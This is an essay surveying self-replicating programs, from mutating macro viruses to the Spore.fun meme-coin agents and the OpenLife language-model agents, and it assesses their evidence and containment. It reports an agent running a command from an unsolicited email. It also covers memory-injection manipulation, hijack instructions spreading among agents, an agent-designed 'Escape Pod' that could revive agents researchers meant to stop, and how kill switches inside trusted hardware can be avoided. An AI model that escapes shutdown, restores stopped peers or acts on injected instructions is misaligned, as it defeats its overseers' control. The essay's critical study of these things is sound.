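Some viruses had already changed by accident. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, an undated essay from the time when macro viruses were spreading fastest, Chess explains why these viruses were especially prone to it. A macro is a small program stored in a document to automate a task. Macro viruses often contained comments, duplicated code and other parts they did not need in order to spread, so damage to those parts did not stop them. Chess reports that almost all of the more than 70 variants of the NPAD virus arose from simple corruption. Viruses written in machine code hardly ever changed by accident, and when they did, they usually stopped working.

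Other macro viruses lost whole parts. In *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, Bontchev describes a virus, Rapi, that failed to copy some of its macros. The reduced virus soon lost more of them, then settled into a smaller form that could still spread. Another virus, Dzt, consisted of two macros. Some antivirus programs mistook it for a different virus and removed only one macro, and the other kept spreading as a new virus. Macros from two viruses on the same computer could also combine into a third virus, which Bontchev called "mating." Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999) notes that some of the reduced forms could no longer replicate.

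Accidental changes could also help a virus avoid detection. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention that corruption altered an unimportant stretch of code in CIH, a machine-code virus. The new variant could still replicate, but most antivirus programs missed it. It would have had an advantage over its parent until antivirus companies updated their software. Chess imagined a similar case, in which one of Dzt's two macros survived because antivirus software recognized only the other. He considered this a crude form of natural selection.

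These cases combine replication, undirected changes that copies inherit, and some differences in survival, which are the ingredients of evolution. Spafford's statement that no computer virus evolves was therefore too sweeping for the macro viruses that became common after he wrote it. But nobody in these accounts followed a lineage to measure selection, or saw accidental changes build up into a new ability. Most of the changes damaged, removed or recombined code that people had written.

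Deliberate attempts had not produced a new ability either. In 2008 Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote that self-evolving malware had yet to appear, apart from some failed attempts. One of these, Zellome, could vary only the code that disguised it, according to Ferrie. In Sperl's 2011 experiments, organisms began to execute stretches of random code as long as 33 instructions without harm, but he did not find that any of this code helped them. Chess had expected that accidental evolution would add to the number of macro viruses, but that people would still write the most important new ones.

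## Self-replicating programs and agents on blockchains, 2022–2026

Ray worried that volunteers who got nothing in return would soon delete Tierra. A blockchain avoids this problem by paying cryptocurrency to the people whose computers run it. It is a ledger of transactions that these computers hold in identical copies and update together. On the Ethereum blockchain, the ledger can also contain programs, known as smart contracts. A contract can hold Ether, Ethereum's currency, and it stays on the ledger even if its author loses interest in it. Running it costs a fee in Ether. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes Ethereum as an "unstoppable computer" and Ether as the energy of its world.

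Blockchains appeal to artificial-life researchers because a program that earned Ether could keep paying for its own execution after its author had left. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, recounts that in 2024 the researchers Hu and Fangting called the blockchain an "unstoppable artificialized nature" and asked how metabolism, reproduction and mutation might work there. "Unstoppable" is too strong in one respect, because a contract does nothing until someone sends it a transaction, and nothing guarantees that anyone will.

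Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, add a theoretical reason for leaving closed systems. Disorder increases in a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, whereas life on Earth keeps its order by taking in sunlight and giving off heat. They suggest that open-ended evolution may also need an open system, since Tierra and Avida stalled after their organisms exhausted a fixed set of possibilities. The physics does not support this step, because a computer running Tierra takes in electricity and gives off heat, so it is open in the same sense as the Earth. Their better argument is that people and markets react unpredictably to what an agent does.

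### A contract that sells pictures of itself

Masumori and colleagues at the company Alternative Machine wrote their paper in 2022. Each of their agents is a contract whose genome determines a branching picture. They adapted the drawing method from Biomorph, a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that grows tree shapes by applying one rule repeatedly, and added genes for color and line thickness. The method suits a blockchain, where storage is expensive, because a short genome can produce an elaborate picture.

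Each agent sells its pictures as non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain entries that record who owns a digital item. The main NFT markets did not let contracts list items for sale, so the agents sell directly to anyone who offers more than their asking price. Once an agent has saved enough Ether, it can reproduce.

Since a contract cannot start a transaction, Masumori and colleagues made it profitable for someone else to do so. Anyone can call an agent's reproduction function and pay the fee. If the agent has enough Ether, it copies itself and pays the caller back more than the fee. The caller chooses when this happens, and the contract's own program determines the result. ETHGlobal's *Cellular Autonoma*, a hackathon project to build a living "cell" out of Ethereum contracts, also had to deal with contracts being unable to start transactions.

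Each offspring receives a mutated copy of its parent's genome, so it looks and behaves a little differently. The code for selling and reproducing is in a single contract that all the agents share, because this was the cheapest arrangement that Masumori and colleagues tested. The arrangement prevents the failure of Sperl's first long run, in which a mutation disabled mutation itself. But it also rules out most of what made Tierra interesting. Tierra's parasites arose because mutations could change how an organism copied itself, which they can't do here.

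Human buyers provide the selection, because agents whose pictures sell at high prices can afford more offspring. Masumori and colleagues therefore call the system "a kind of interactive evolutionary computation." It resembles the web art projects of the 1990s, but visitors to those projects rated pictures instead of buying them.

In 2022 Masumori and colleagues ran the system on Rinkeby, a network for testing Ethereum programs, where it produced a family tree of 225 agents. This showed that the contracts could sell pictures, collect payment and reproduce, but not that strangers would spend real money on the pictures, because Ether on a test network has no market value. Masumori and colleagues do not describe how the pictures or the agents' behavior changed over the generations. They promised to put a final version on Ethereum's main network before the conference the paper was written for,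 but there seems to be no public record that they did.

They wanted to create agents that live for themselves, "not as a tool for humans." After deployment, they wrote, "we are not in control of them." They would only sell the agents services, such as a sales website, and anyone else could do the same. But an agent that can reproduce only by selling pictures would be independent only in having no owner, since it depends entirely on human taste, much as garden flowers do.

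Masumori and colleagues describe no way to stop the agents and no other deliberate safeguard, but their design is well contained. Ethereum contracts run inside a virtual machine, so, like Tierra's organisms, they cannot access files on the computers that run them. Every copy also costs Ether, which limits the population to what buyers will support. An agent that runs out of Ether stops acting, but its code remains on the ledger and could become active again if someone bought a picture. The three researchers have since turned to language-model agents on the open internet in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026).

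### Protecting a program from its host

A language model is far too large to run as a smart contract, so an agent that uses one has to run on an ordinary server, whose owner can normally read the agent's passwords, take its money or rewrite its instructions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that giving such an agent a cryptocurrency account does not make it independent. The survey distinguishes "intelligence autonomy," the ability to decide what to do, from "execution autonomy," the ability to keep running without anyone's permission. Masumori's contracts have a good deal of execution autonomy and hardly any intelligence autonomy, while the reverse is true of most language-model agents.

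Developers have tried to combine the two using trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make processors with this feature, which cloud companies adopted to protect customers' data.

An agent's program starts inside the protected area and generates its private key there. This key is the secret number that authorizes payments from a cryptocurrency account, and since it never leaves the protected area, nobody else can spend the agent's money. The processor can also sign a statement containing a fingerprint of the code it is running. Anyone can compare this with the fingerprint of the published program to confirm that the operator has not altered the code, a check called remote attestation.

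Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes an early use of the method. The agent, TEE_HEE, had sole control of an account on the social network X and could send and receive Ether. Its makers wanted to prove that no person was secretly writing its posts. The hardware can provide good evidence of this, but people had still written the program, and other users could influence the agent by replying to it.

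Ray's virtual machine protected the computer from the organisms, whereas a trusted execution environment uses hardware to protect the program from the computer's owner. The owner can still switch the machine off, so Hu and Rong emphasize networks on which many people rent out protected servers for cryptocurrency. In principle, an agent with money could move to another server if it lost its first one.

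### Spore.fun

Phala Network rents out servers of this kind. Its founder, Marvin Tong, and his team launched Spore.fun on December 25, 2024, as a public experiment in which language-model agents would have to earn enough money to keep running, and could reproduce if they succeeded. In *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, Tong (2024) told readers that the game was not designed to make them rich. He argued that only AI should create AI, because anything people design inherits their limitations. He hoped millions of agents would evolve without human oversight, and thought they would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

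Each agent begins by issuing its own "meme coin," a cryptocurrency whose value depends almost entirely on its popularity. The agent then posts on X to attract buyers. Its fitness is the coin's total valuation, which is the price multiplied by the number of coins. The agent may reproduce when this valuation reaches $500,000.

According to 0xjs, a cryptocurrency writer who described the project in its first week, each agent kept 10 percent of its coins, which would be worth $50,000 on paper at the $500,000 threshold. Selling them all at once would bring in less, since a large sale lowers the price. The agent sold a small part of its holding to finance the next generation, and each child gave 5 percent of its own coins to its parent. Agents also had to pay rent for their servers.

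All the agents used the same language model. An offspring inherited a randomly altered file of settings, such as how often to post, how to phrase its prompts and when to trade. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) reports that a parent produced two offspring when it reached the threshold, and that people who owned the parent's coins voted on what the offspring would be like. The voting conflicts with Tong's principle that only AI should create AI. It gave people with money a way to steer the outcome, and Phala warned that manipulators could exploit it to distort the results and the markets.

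Accounts differ on how agents died. Hu and Rong write that an agent destroyed itself if it failed to reach the threshold within a set period, such as 14 days, and that its remaining money went to a common treasury. Chaffer and colleagues write that an agent died when its valuation fell below a certain level, and that its parent inherited the money. The team may have changed the rules, but in both versions an agent's survival depended on the price of its coin.

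The original agent produced two children, named Adam and Eve. Hu and Rong count six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. Six days into the experiment, 0xjs reported that the original agent's coin was valued at $40 million. By May 18, 2025, the valuation had fallen 97 percent, to $1.1 million, and all thirteen of the agent's descendants were dead. The agent's account held about $114,000.

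Trading bots known as snipers contributed to the losses. Transactions on a blockchain are public, so the bots could watch the accounts that paid for new coins and buy up the early supply the moment a coin appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers first spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but legitimate users complained that this was unfair. The next version tried candidates one after another, abandoned any that attracted suspicious buying, and published a coin's address only when the buying looked normal. Hu and Rong write that snipers had wiped out "Generation 1," although the original agent survived. They are probably numbering the launch methods, not the generations of the family tree.

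The agents stored past exchanges and drew on them when writing new posts, which let other people influence what they wrote. Hostile users repeated an insult until an agent began to echo it. In another case, a flood of messages about "Betty's token" led an agent to treat the token as its own.

Hu and Rong were most impressed by the behavior of Adam and Eve, two agents with identical settings. When the developers proposed letting the community add traits to their offspring, Adam posted that its children should have "no human-interaction features," while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then drew up different rules for the two lineages. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, and most would fail, though a few might be hugely successful. Eve's would accept traits proposed by people, limit how much any one person could contribute, and set aside fixed shares of their money for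 running costs.

### Evolution or speculation

Suzuki cites Spore.fun as a demonstration of open-ended evolution. Hu and Rong ask only whether such systems could achieve it. They do see early signs of it in the split between Adam and Eve, which they call "cultural speciation," and in the contest with the snipers, which they compare to the races between hosts and parasites in Tierra.

The comparison with Tierra fails because people wrote the programs on both sides. Tierra's hosts became resistant through mutation and selection, whereas Spore.fun's programmers rewrote the software when they noticed that launches were failing. Hu and Rong acknowledge that later generations would not have survived without this help, and they wonder whether the agents were evolving "in the wild."

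The split between Adam and Eve is weak evidence too. Language models generate words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently even if nothing has happened to them in the meantime. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate experiences but concede that nobody could reproduce it exactly. One pair of answers is not enough to tell whether experience or chance caused the difference. Tong, rather than the agents, then turned the answers into different ways of life for the agents' descendants.

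Hu and Rong consider memory the driver of novelty, because it was the only part of an agent that its surroundings could change directly. But evolution requires offspring to inherit what makes their parents successful. Hu and Rong say that offspring inherit their parents' settings, but do not show that they inherit memories. They also do not trace any mutation in the settings to a difference in survival. With only thirteen births, such an effect would have been hard to separate from luck, even with the measures of open-endedness that Bedau and others had developed for closed systems.

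Speculation explains the results better. A developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that people bought Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as they existed. The buyers could not yet have seen how either agent behaved, so they were betting on the project or on each other's enthusiasm. Hu and Rong agree that such hype could affect an agent's early prospects more than anything in its code. The decline also fits this explanation. If selection had been improving the agents, later generations should have survived better, but the family shrank after the third generation and only the founder was left. 0xjs was hopeful about the future but judged Spore.fun to be "mainly a hype token" at the time.

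Such prices do not require evolution. The artist Andy Ayrey created an earlier agent, the chatbot Truth Terminal, in 2024. It became known for its absurd posts on X and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. GOAT, a meme coin associated with it, reached a valuation of $1 billion, although the chatbot did not reproduce or mutate. Buyers were evidently willing to pay for a share in an entertaining AI. Spore.fun's agents competed for the same attention, so a rising price was a poor sign that they were becoming more capable.

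Programs reproduced with inherited variation, and some left more offspring than others. But the experiment was too short, the population too small and human intervention too frequent to show adaptation, let alone an unending supply of new forms. Tierra's first runs offered much better evidence of evolution, because Ray could isolate a mutant, repeat a contest between two organisms and see the same one win.

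### Why people build such agents

For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed a small group of developers, founders and researchers about agents that hold their own keys, and analyzed public talks by prominent people in the field. They found that the main motive for such agents was distrust of people. One developer said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do." Another pointed out that if an agent holds the keys to its coins, its creator cannot suddenly sell them all and leave other buyers with worthless ones. Interviewees also distrusted companies and institutions that could alter or censor a service.

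These motives are largely political. Those who held them wanted agents to manage shared funds, moderate online organizations or distribute grants, because they thought code anyone could check would be less corruptible than a manager. Hu and colleagues do not report curiosity about evolution as a main motive.

The case for trusting such agents is weaker than the interviewees suggested. Remote attestation can show that an agent is running the published program, but not that the program will make good decisions. Builders remove human control to make an agent trustworthy, but then cannot correct it when its language model makes a mistake, which Hu and colleagues call a paradox. The case of Betty's token shows that outsiders can mislead an agent without changing its code. Keeping the keys from the creator also does not stop other large holders from selling.

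It is harder to tell how much profit motivated the builders. The founder of one infrastructure company warned that "the horror of crypto is that everything becomes a market," and Hu and colleagues treat speculation mostly as a side effect. But several of their interviewees worked for businesses that supply the technology, and people may talk more readily to researchers about their principles than about their earnings. The researchers also found many participants through personal contacts, so the group may have been unusually like-minded. By December 2024, the coins associated with such agents were worth about $10 billion in total, which suggests that money mattered a great deal to buyers, even if it mattered less to builders.

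The motives behind the two replication projects differed. Masumori and colleagues present theirs as an experiment in open-ended evolution, though they also mention being paid for the services they provide to the agents. Tong expressed some of the same curiosity, comparing Spore.fun to watching an ant farm, but he also believed that AI should free itself from human oversight. He had a commercial interest too, since the agents had to rent computing from a network his company had built, and Phala uses the project on its website to advertise its services.

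### Who could stop Spore.fun

Hu and Rong report that Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch with which they could end any agent "at will." One of the builders told Hu and colleagues that the server automatically stopped running an agent if its valuation fell for two weeks. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, an August 2026 paper about agents designed to outlive their owners, is wrong to cite Spore.fun as evidence that agents can already operate "with no human able to reach in and stop them."

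Unlike the self-destruct code in Askenazi's replicators, the switch was sensibly placed outside the agents, so no change in an agent's settings could remove it. The automatic rule, however, responded only to a falling price, so it would not have stopped an agent that made money by misleading its buyers. The developers would have had to notice and intervene.

Other companies could also have stopped an agent or severely hindered it. X limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number for some kinds of automated access, and in April 2025 adopted a policy that let it suspend accounts it considered inauthentic. An agent without an X account would have lost its main way of finding buyers. A game developer told Hu and colleagues that most current agents would collapse if they lost their data or access to outside services.

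These controls might not work on an agent built to avoid them. Another developer said that a kill switch is very difficult to include inside a trusted execution environment unless the designer plans for one, and that it is hard to prove an agent will never start again after a shutdown. Whoever deploys the agent decides whether to include such controls, as did anyone who wrote a new version of Tierra.

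The harm Spore.fun risked was mostly financial. Tong warned people "do not invest money lightly," but the coins were on public sale, and Hu and Rong question whether buyers understood the risks. *Ode to tunnel vision*, a post on an AI safety forum, called it "mildly concerning" that a $10 billion market for "rogue AI" had developed with so little protest. The valuation is a poor guide to the danger because it measures what people paid for coins, not what the agents could do. The post's point about the lack of scrutiny is stronger, since Tong's team released reproducing agents into a market full of strangers and discovered the snipers and the memory attacks only afterward.

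In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents may soon be able to pay for and extend their own operation without people. Suzuki's own experiment shows that such agents may still depend heavily on an operator. He built an agent whose neural network is derived mathematically from its private key, so that the blockchain rejects any attempt to substitute another. The agent does not reproduce. It ran for 2.36 days on a test network of the Solana blockchain, and the computer hosting it had to resume the run twice. Its operator could have halted or seized it at any time.

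## Language-model agents as artificial life on the open internet

The contracts that Masumori's group tested in 2022 could do little besides sell pictures and copy themselves. On March 27, 2026, the group started the first of six agents with far more freedom. Each agent was a program that repeatedly prompted a language model for its next action and carried it out with software tools. It could write and run code, send e-mail and publish on the open internet. The first agent named itself sami and wrote about its experiences online. In *$600 to Live*, sami (2026) reported that its instructions were simply "Live freely."

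In the OpenLife project, Masumori and colleagues asked whether artificial agents could become candidates for lasting artificial life in the open world, under what conditions, and what observers would see. They consider an agent lifelike to the extent that its own activity helps it go on existing, an idea from a tradition that defines life by self-maintenance. Unlike Ray, they do not require self-copying or open-ended evolution.

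### Models, memory and money

The agents sami and uro ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agent named me on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nyx on Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that ran locally. A seventh agent, kei, changed code and settings under human supervision and was not meant to live for itself.

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenLife uses OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging services and runs it on a schedule. Each time it runs the model, OpenClaw supplies text files describing the agent's identity and how it should act. The agent can rewrite these files, so one session can influence the next.

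Besides the files, the agents have a larger memory, a network of short statements that the language model links when it classifies them as related by cause, time or motive. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's network contained 2,690 items. In a test with twelve questions, answers based on this network scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance, compared with 2.36 when the model received an index of the whole memory. Twelve questions are too few to show that the difference is real, but using the network took about a twenty-eighth as much text per question, which mattered because the agents paid for every call to a model.

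Each agent began with $600. According to sami, its creator explained on the third day that the money was meant to last thirty days, after which it would have to earn its living or die. A timer was already waking sami every five minutes, day and night. It woke more than forty times with nothing to do and spent $0.85 of a $1 daily budget recording that it was going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

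Earning money proved much harder. In *Week 1*, sami (2026) reported that it had produced 32 articles and three products, spent $101 and earned nothing. It had submitted code to a project offering a total of $375 in rewards, but the project's page disappeared (sami, 2026, *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget*). GitHub, a site for sharing code, banned its account on the seventh day, and two publishing sites later banned it too.

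None of the six agents earned enough to keep running before its money ran out. Masumori and colleagues attribute this to the agents' difficulty sustaining work without an assigned task, and to the phone checks and tests for human users that repeatedly blocked them online. From May 9, the researchers paid the agents a "basic income" of $15 a day, which ended the test of survival. According to sami's *What I'm Selling and Why It Costs Five Dollars*, an agent that used up its allowance stopped only until the next morning, when the limit reset.

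The agent made its first sale in mid-June, about twelve weeks into the experiment, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of twenty of its essays. This was enough to cover eight hours of its allowance. By its ninety-ninth day, the agent still had only one buyer, according to sami in *The Second Hundred*.

How much sami spent is unclear. It reported spending about $870 after 58 days and, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, $2,370 after 79 days. These amounts are exactly $15 and $30 a day, so they are probably not records of what it spent. The researchers' figures imply a little over $1,100 by mid-June. The 79-day post also reports $50 from a client in the second week, but the researchers call the book sale the first income an agent earned outside the tasks they assigned. Both statements could be true if the researchers had arranged the earlier job. Even counting both payments, income covered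 less than 5 percent of sami's costs. The agents used models from early 2026, so their failure is weak evidence about the more capable models that followed.

### Scams, proof of life and a thousand pieces of music

Many people and programs tried to use the agents. One agent, liv, received an access key for an online service in an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. This caused no serious harm. Afterward, the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact, and when one agent exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the others received a warning.

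They also wanted a way to tell a self-directed agent from a person who prompts a language model and posts the results as an agent's work. Sami proposed a scheme, which the others adopted, that requires an agent to pass an authentication test by itself, show a continuous record of running on its own budget, and obtain signatures from established agents that recognize it as the same individual over time. Agents provide these signatures by signing a digital fingerprint of one another's memories.

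The third requirement is the hardest to fake, but how much it proves depends on who is already in the group. One research team ran all six agents, so the agents' signatures could show that they recognized each other but would give an outsider little reason to believe that nobody was directing them.

The agents also designed an "Escape Pod" that would move an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere if the computer running it failed. The other agents would first have to agree that it was dead. Masumori and colleagues describe this as mutual aid and do not report that any agent used it.

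Much of the agents' output had no obvious connection with survival. The agent uro produced more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv turned artificial-life models into animations made of text characters. In *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me*, sami (2026) reports having written 295 essays by July 14. Sami also built a small game at a stranger's suggestion and a chat room meant to admit only AI agents. The researchers had not assigned these works, but a language model that has learned from human writing, music and code can produce such things without a will to live.

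### What the prompts and training could explain

OpenClaw's standard instructions described the agent as a "personal assistant" and told it not to "pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking." The OpenLife researchers removed both passages and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world." They also changed the labels in its past conversations from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other."

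After the new instructions, the agents became much more active without being asked. The researchers analyzed about 10,500 messages on the chat service Discord, counting a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes, and found that the spontaneous share rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new instructions. Their measure also does not separate an agent's initiative from the timers and background processes that kept prompting it to act.

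Even the date of the change is uncertain. The researchers place it in late April, but according to sami's account of its first week, it and a collaborator rewrote the instructions on the fifth day, around the start of April. Sami's instructions may have changed before the others', though this is not in either account. If so, some of the activity that the researchers count as before the change came after it.

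People also influenced the agents in more ordinary ways. The researchers report that the agents responded to a hostile internet by writing less and choosing subjects only they could write about. But in sami's account of the first week, "someone" told it to stop summarizing the news and write about itself. Its next article, "I Die Every 30 Minutes," received more than 200 views, compared with three at most for its news summaries, and the agent may have learned from that success.

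Training could explain much of the rest. Language models learn from text that includes stories about machines afraid of death, so an agent told that it will die when its money runs out can write movingly about death whether or not it has any drive to survive. The agents' signature scheme, which they call a Web of Trust, shares its name and basic idea with a method that users of encrypted e-mail adopted in the 1990s. Tierra's first parasites are better evidence of novelty, because Ray had not written any parasite for them to imitate.

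The agents became easier to tell apart by their self-directed writing, but remained hard to distinguish in conversation on Discord. The researchers converted the writing into numerical summaries of its content and measured how well each agent's work formed a separate group. Separation rose from almost nothing in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level.

Different models alone would not explain a rise over time, so accumulated memory probably contributed. Comparing the agents that shared a model, sami with uro and liv with ne, could have helped test this, but the researchers give only a combined score for all six. To find out what the threat of death contributed, they would also have to run similar agents with the same memories and tools but no budget limit.

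### Persistence without a population

Ray and Hart's four conditions for natural selection were self-copying, a turnover of generations, inheritance and variation. OpenLife has no self-copying, because the researchers created every agent. The nearest thing to a generation is a session, in which an agent starts without memory, reads the files the previous session left and may revise them for the next. An agent can pass on changes this way, but each session has only one successor, so no version of an agent can become more common than another.

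The six agents varied, partly because the researchers had given them different models and partly because they had accumulated different memories. Selection could not act on this variation because none of the agents reproduced. A background process filtered each agent's lessons, adding those that recurred across several experiences to its file of rules, but this is learning within one individual.

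Reproduction and selection would not be difficult to add to OpenLife. An agent consists mainly of text files, a memory network and access to a model, which someone could copy to a second computer. The two agents would start with the same memories and then diverge. If agents received no allowance and had to earn the cost of each copy, those that earned more would leave more descendants. Spore.fun had already tried something similar.

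To evolve, agents must also produce copies that vary. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies the file of numbers that defines it makes an exact duplicate, so it replicates but cannot evolve. This is less of an obstacle for agents like OpenLife's, whose memories could vary and pass to their offspring even if the model stayed the same.

Hintze tested a kind of reproduction in which the model itself can vary. The "genome" is a 1,791-byte program that builds a very small language model and trains it to recite the program. The recitation becomes the next genome, and any mistakes are mutations. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal. Hintze then gave the program comments, which the computer copies but never executes. One mutant passed a harmless mistake in a comment to all 20 of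 its offspring.

In further tests, selection improved these small models. It also favored accurate copying, and a language model can reduce its copying errors to zero, which ends evolution. Sperl's first population had stopped changing for much the same reason. Hintze kept the programs in a sandbox without network access. Five of nine leading models wrote a working genome when given a description of the task, but Hintze considers reproduction by teaching offspring technically and economically infeasible for large models for now. The experiment shows that language models can in principle meet the Darwinian conditions, which OpenLife's agents do not meet.

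### The case for calling them artificial life

OpenLife is at least a candidate for life under a definition based on self-maintenance. The agents changed their habits when money was short, repaired parts of their working arrangements and kept records for their successors. But people paid the agents' bills, created their accounts and fixed their failures. The difficulty is how little the agents' own efforts contributed to their survival, not dependence itself, since living things also depend on others. Masumori and colleagues claim only to have created a practical way to study artificial life, not artificial life itself.

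In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that groups of language-model agents with lasting memories, shared tools and some freedom to act can serve as a new medium for artificial life, alongside software, robots and chemistry. They regard a single language model as inert. The agents in these groups are complicated, but they communicate in ordinary language, so researchers can read their messages and ask them questions. Ray, by contrast, had to work through machine code to find out how a parasite reproduced.

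This is an advantage, but agents' explanations can be wrong or deceptive. Najarro and colleagues recommend checking them against other evidence, and sami's conflicting accounts of its spending show why. They also say that a result should hold up when researchers change incidental details of a system. OpenLife has not yet met this standard, because its researchers kept adding processes, sensors and tools during a single run. Masumori's group defends these changes as part of studying how agents and their surroundings develop together. This approach is reasonable for exploring what agents need, but it makes it hard to determine which change produced which behavior.

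Their survey includes two other projects from 2026 with agents in open settings. In *Agents of Chaos*, six agents on separate virtual machines used OpenClaw, Discord, e-mail and commands that could alter their computers. They taught one another procedures, but unsafe instructions, confusion about identity and destructive actions also spread among them. The *Moltbook Observatory Archive* records millions of interactions over several months on Moltbook, a social network used mainly by AI agents. Some accounts spread spam or instructions meant to hijack other agents, and agents sometimes objected.

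In their survey, Najarro and colleagues see early forms of artificial life in both projects. Both provide good evidence that behavior can spread through a group of agents, but the survey describes no reproduction in either. It contrasts such work with TerraLingua, a closed, simulated world in which agents have limited resources and finite lives, and later agents can use what earlier ones made. TerraLingua is closer to biology than OpenLife in one respect, because its agents actually disappear.

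At the field's annual conference, ALIFE 2026, Amber Hu, Rong and Joel Lehman organized a workshop on observing AI agents as biologists observe wild animals. According to its description, agents now "reproduce through code forking, and evolve under genuine selection pressure." Forking means copying a program and developing the copy separately. When people fork agents, they decide what to copy, much as breeders do. Spore.fun, one of the description's main examples, did not demonstrate adaptation. According to sami's *What It's Like to Read a Paper About Yourself* (2026), OpenLife's agents took part in the workshop as authors of a paper based on their answers to a survey. These answers are useful for studying how the agents describe themselves, but they do not show that the agents are alive.

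### How much control the researchers kept

Unlike Tierra's organisms, OpenLife's agents could run commands on ordinary computers and reach other people's services, and one agent, sami, had a cryptocurrency wallet. Containing them therefore depended mainly on supervision. Masumori and colleagues write that people limited the agents' resources, monitored their behavior and could halt any of them. The researchers are also cautious about releasing the full code because others could misuse it.

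They do not say who watched the agents, how often, or how quickly someone could intervene. In liv's case, the command ran before anyone had checked the e-mail. They also do not say whether the spending limit covered money in a wallet, and they mention no outside ethics review.

sami identified itself as an autonomous AI agent on its public profile and usually in its articles. But the researchers describe no rule requiring the agents to identify themselves to everyone they e-mailed or worked with. A programmer reviewing one of sami's contributions might not have known that he was spending time on an experiment.

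Website owners could do little to object except close accounts. Within hours of GitHub banning sami, collaborators gave it another server for its code and its own rented computer. The researchers treat such bans as one of the obstacles an agent faces in a world built for humans. A ban can also be a refusal to take part, like the requests from two people that Ray's team remove Tierra from their machines.

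By mid-June, Masumori and colleagues had not seen the agents escalate harmfully or try to escape their containment, though they say this does not guarantee safety. The researchers suggest that agents may remain compatible with people because they depend on human money, services and recognition. If so, this safeguard would weaken as the experiment succeeded, because an agent that could pay for itself and move between computers would need its supervisors less. With the Escape Pod, other agents might also restore an agent that the researchers had meant to stop, unless they could tell a deliberate shutdown from a broken computer.

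## Ethical rules for releasing evolving systems

The OpenLife researchers decided for themselves how much freedom to give their agents, as Ray, Sperl and the founders of Spore.fun had done before them. They had little guidance from their field. Farmer and Belin wrote in 1990 that all responsible researchers kept evolving programs in specialized environments, but this was a custom that nobody could enforce. Spafford and Bontchev objected more firmly to releasing self-copying code, but they worked in a different field, computer security.

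### What the field has written down

Artificial-life researchers acknowledged the gap in 2000. *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, by Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, listed fourteen challenges for the field after a discussion at its seventh international conference. The last was to establish ethical principles. Ray was one of the paper's nine authors and had hoped to open his reserve that same summer.

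Bedau and colleagues sorted the ethical issues into four groups: the protection of the biosphere, the value people place on human life, the treatment of newly created life forms, and the exploitation of the research, for example by armies and companies. Release falls in the first group. They wrote that organisms able to spread and evolve by themselves could change the biosphere quickly and irreversibly, and asked whether anyone has a right to introduce them to solve an immediate problem. They had the same concern about artificial organisms on the internet, and invited readers to imagine how much worse computer viruses would be if they evolved spontaneously.

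The nine researchers left the question open. They hoped for significant progress within a decade on at least the first ten problems, which did not include ethics.

The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL), which runs the field's annual conference and its main journal, has since adopted a *Code of Conduct* that covers how members treat one another but contains nothing about releasing replicators. The code forbids threats, harassment and belittling other people's work, and one clause warns members not to over-interpret their results in support of discriminatory assumptions. Elsewhere, ISAL commits itself in general terms to "high ethical standards in scientific work." Its website menu lists the code and an anti-harassment policy for conferences, but no policy on release.

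The society therefore seems never to have adopted such a rule, although a researcher's university could still impose one. ISAL would have some means of enforcing it, because it can already ban people who violate the code from its events and publications. A ban would matter to academics like Masumori's group but would hardly affect Sperl, who posted his work independently, or Tong, who was running a company.

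### How the researchers spoke of creation

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich studied the artificial-life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s, when Ray was developing his plans. According to the University of California Press's page for Helmreich's 1998 book, *Silicon Second Nature*, these scientists viewed self-replicating programs, including computer viruses, as new forms of life. A Publishers Weekly review of the book adds that some of them saw themselves as the vanguard of evolution, with a mission to colonize new realms with their offspring. Helmreich traced this attitude to influences including science fiction, biblical images of creation and the American frontier spirit. According to Times Higher Education's *Scientists who need to get ALife*, he also argued that the researchers' ideas about kinship, gender and economics influenced the worlds they programmed.

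*Silicon Second Nature* (2001) is a review of Helmreich's book by a reader who disagreed with it so often that they needed a pad of paper on the train to list their objections. The reviewer understood Helmreich to be saying that the researchers' backgrounds had contaminated everything they did, which is a much stronger claim than that they sometimes talked like settlers.

Ray spoke of creating life and giving it a reserve, yet he confined his organisms to a virtual machine and put organic life first, which suggests that such talk is a poor guide to how careful someone will be. The language may have had more influence on what he overlooked, since the idea of a frontier implies empty territory and every machine on the internet belonged to somebody. His team spent far more effort on whether organisms could escape than on whether the people using the computers had agreed to host them.

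### Answering for what evolution produced

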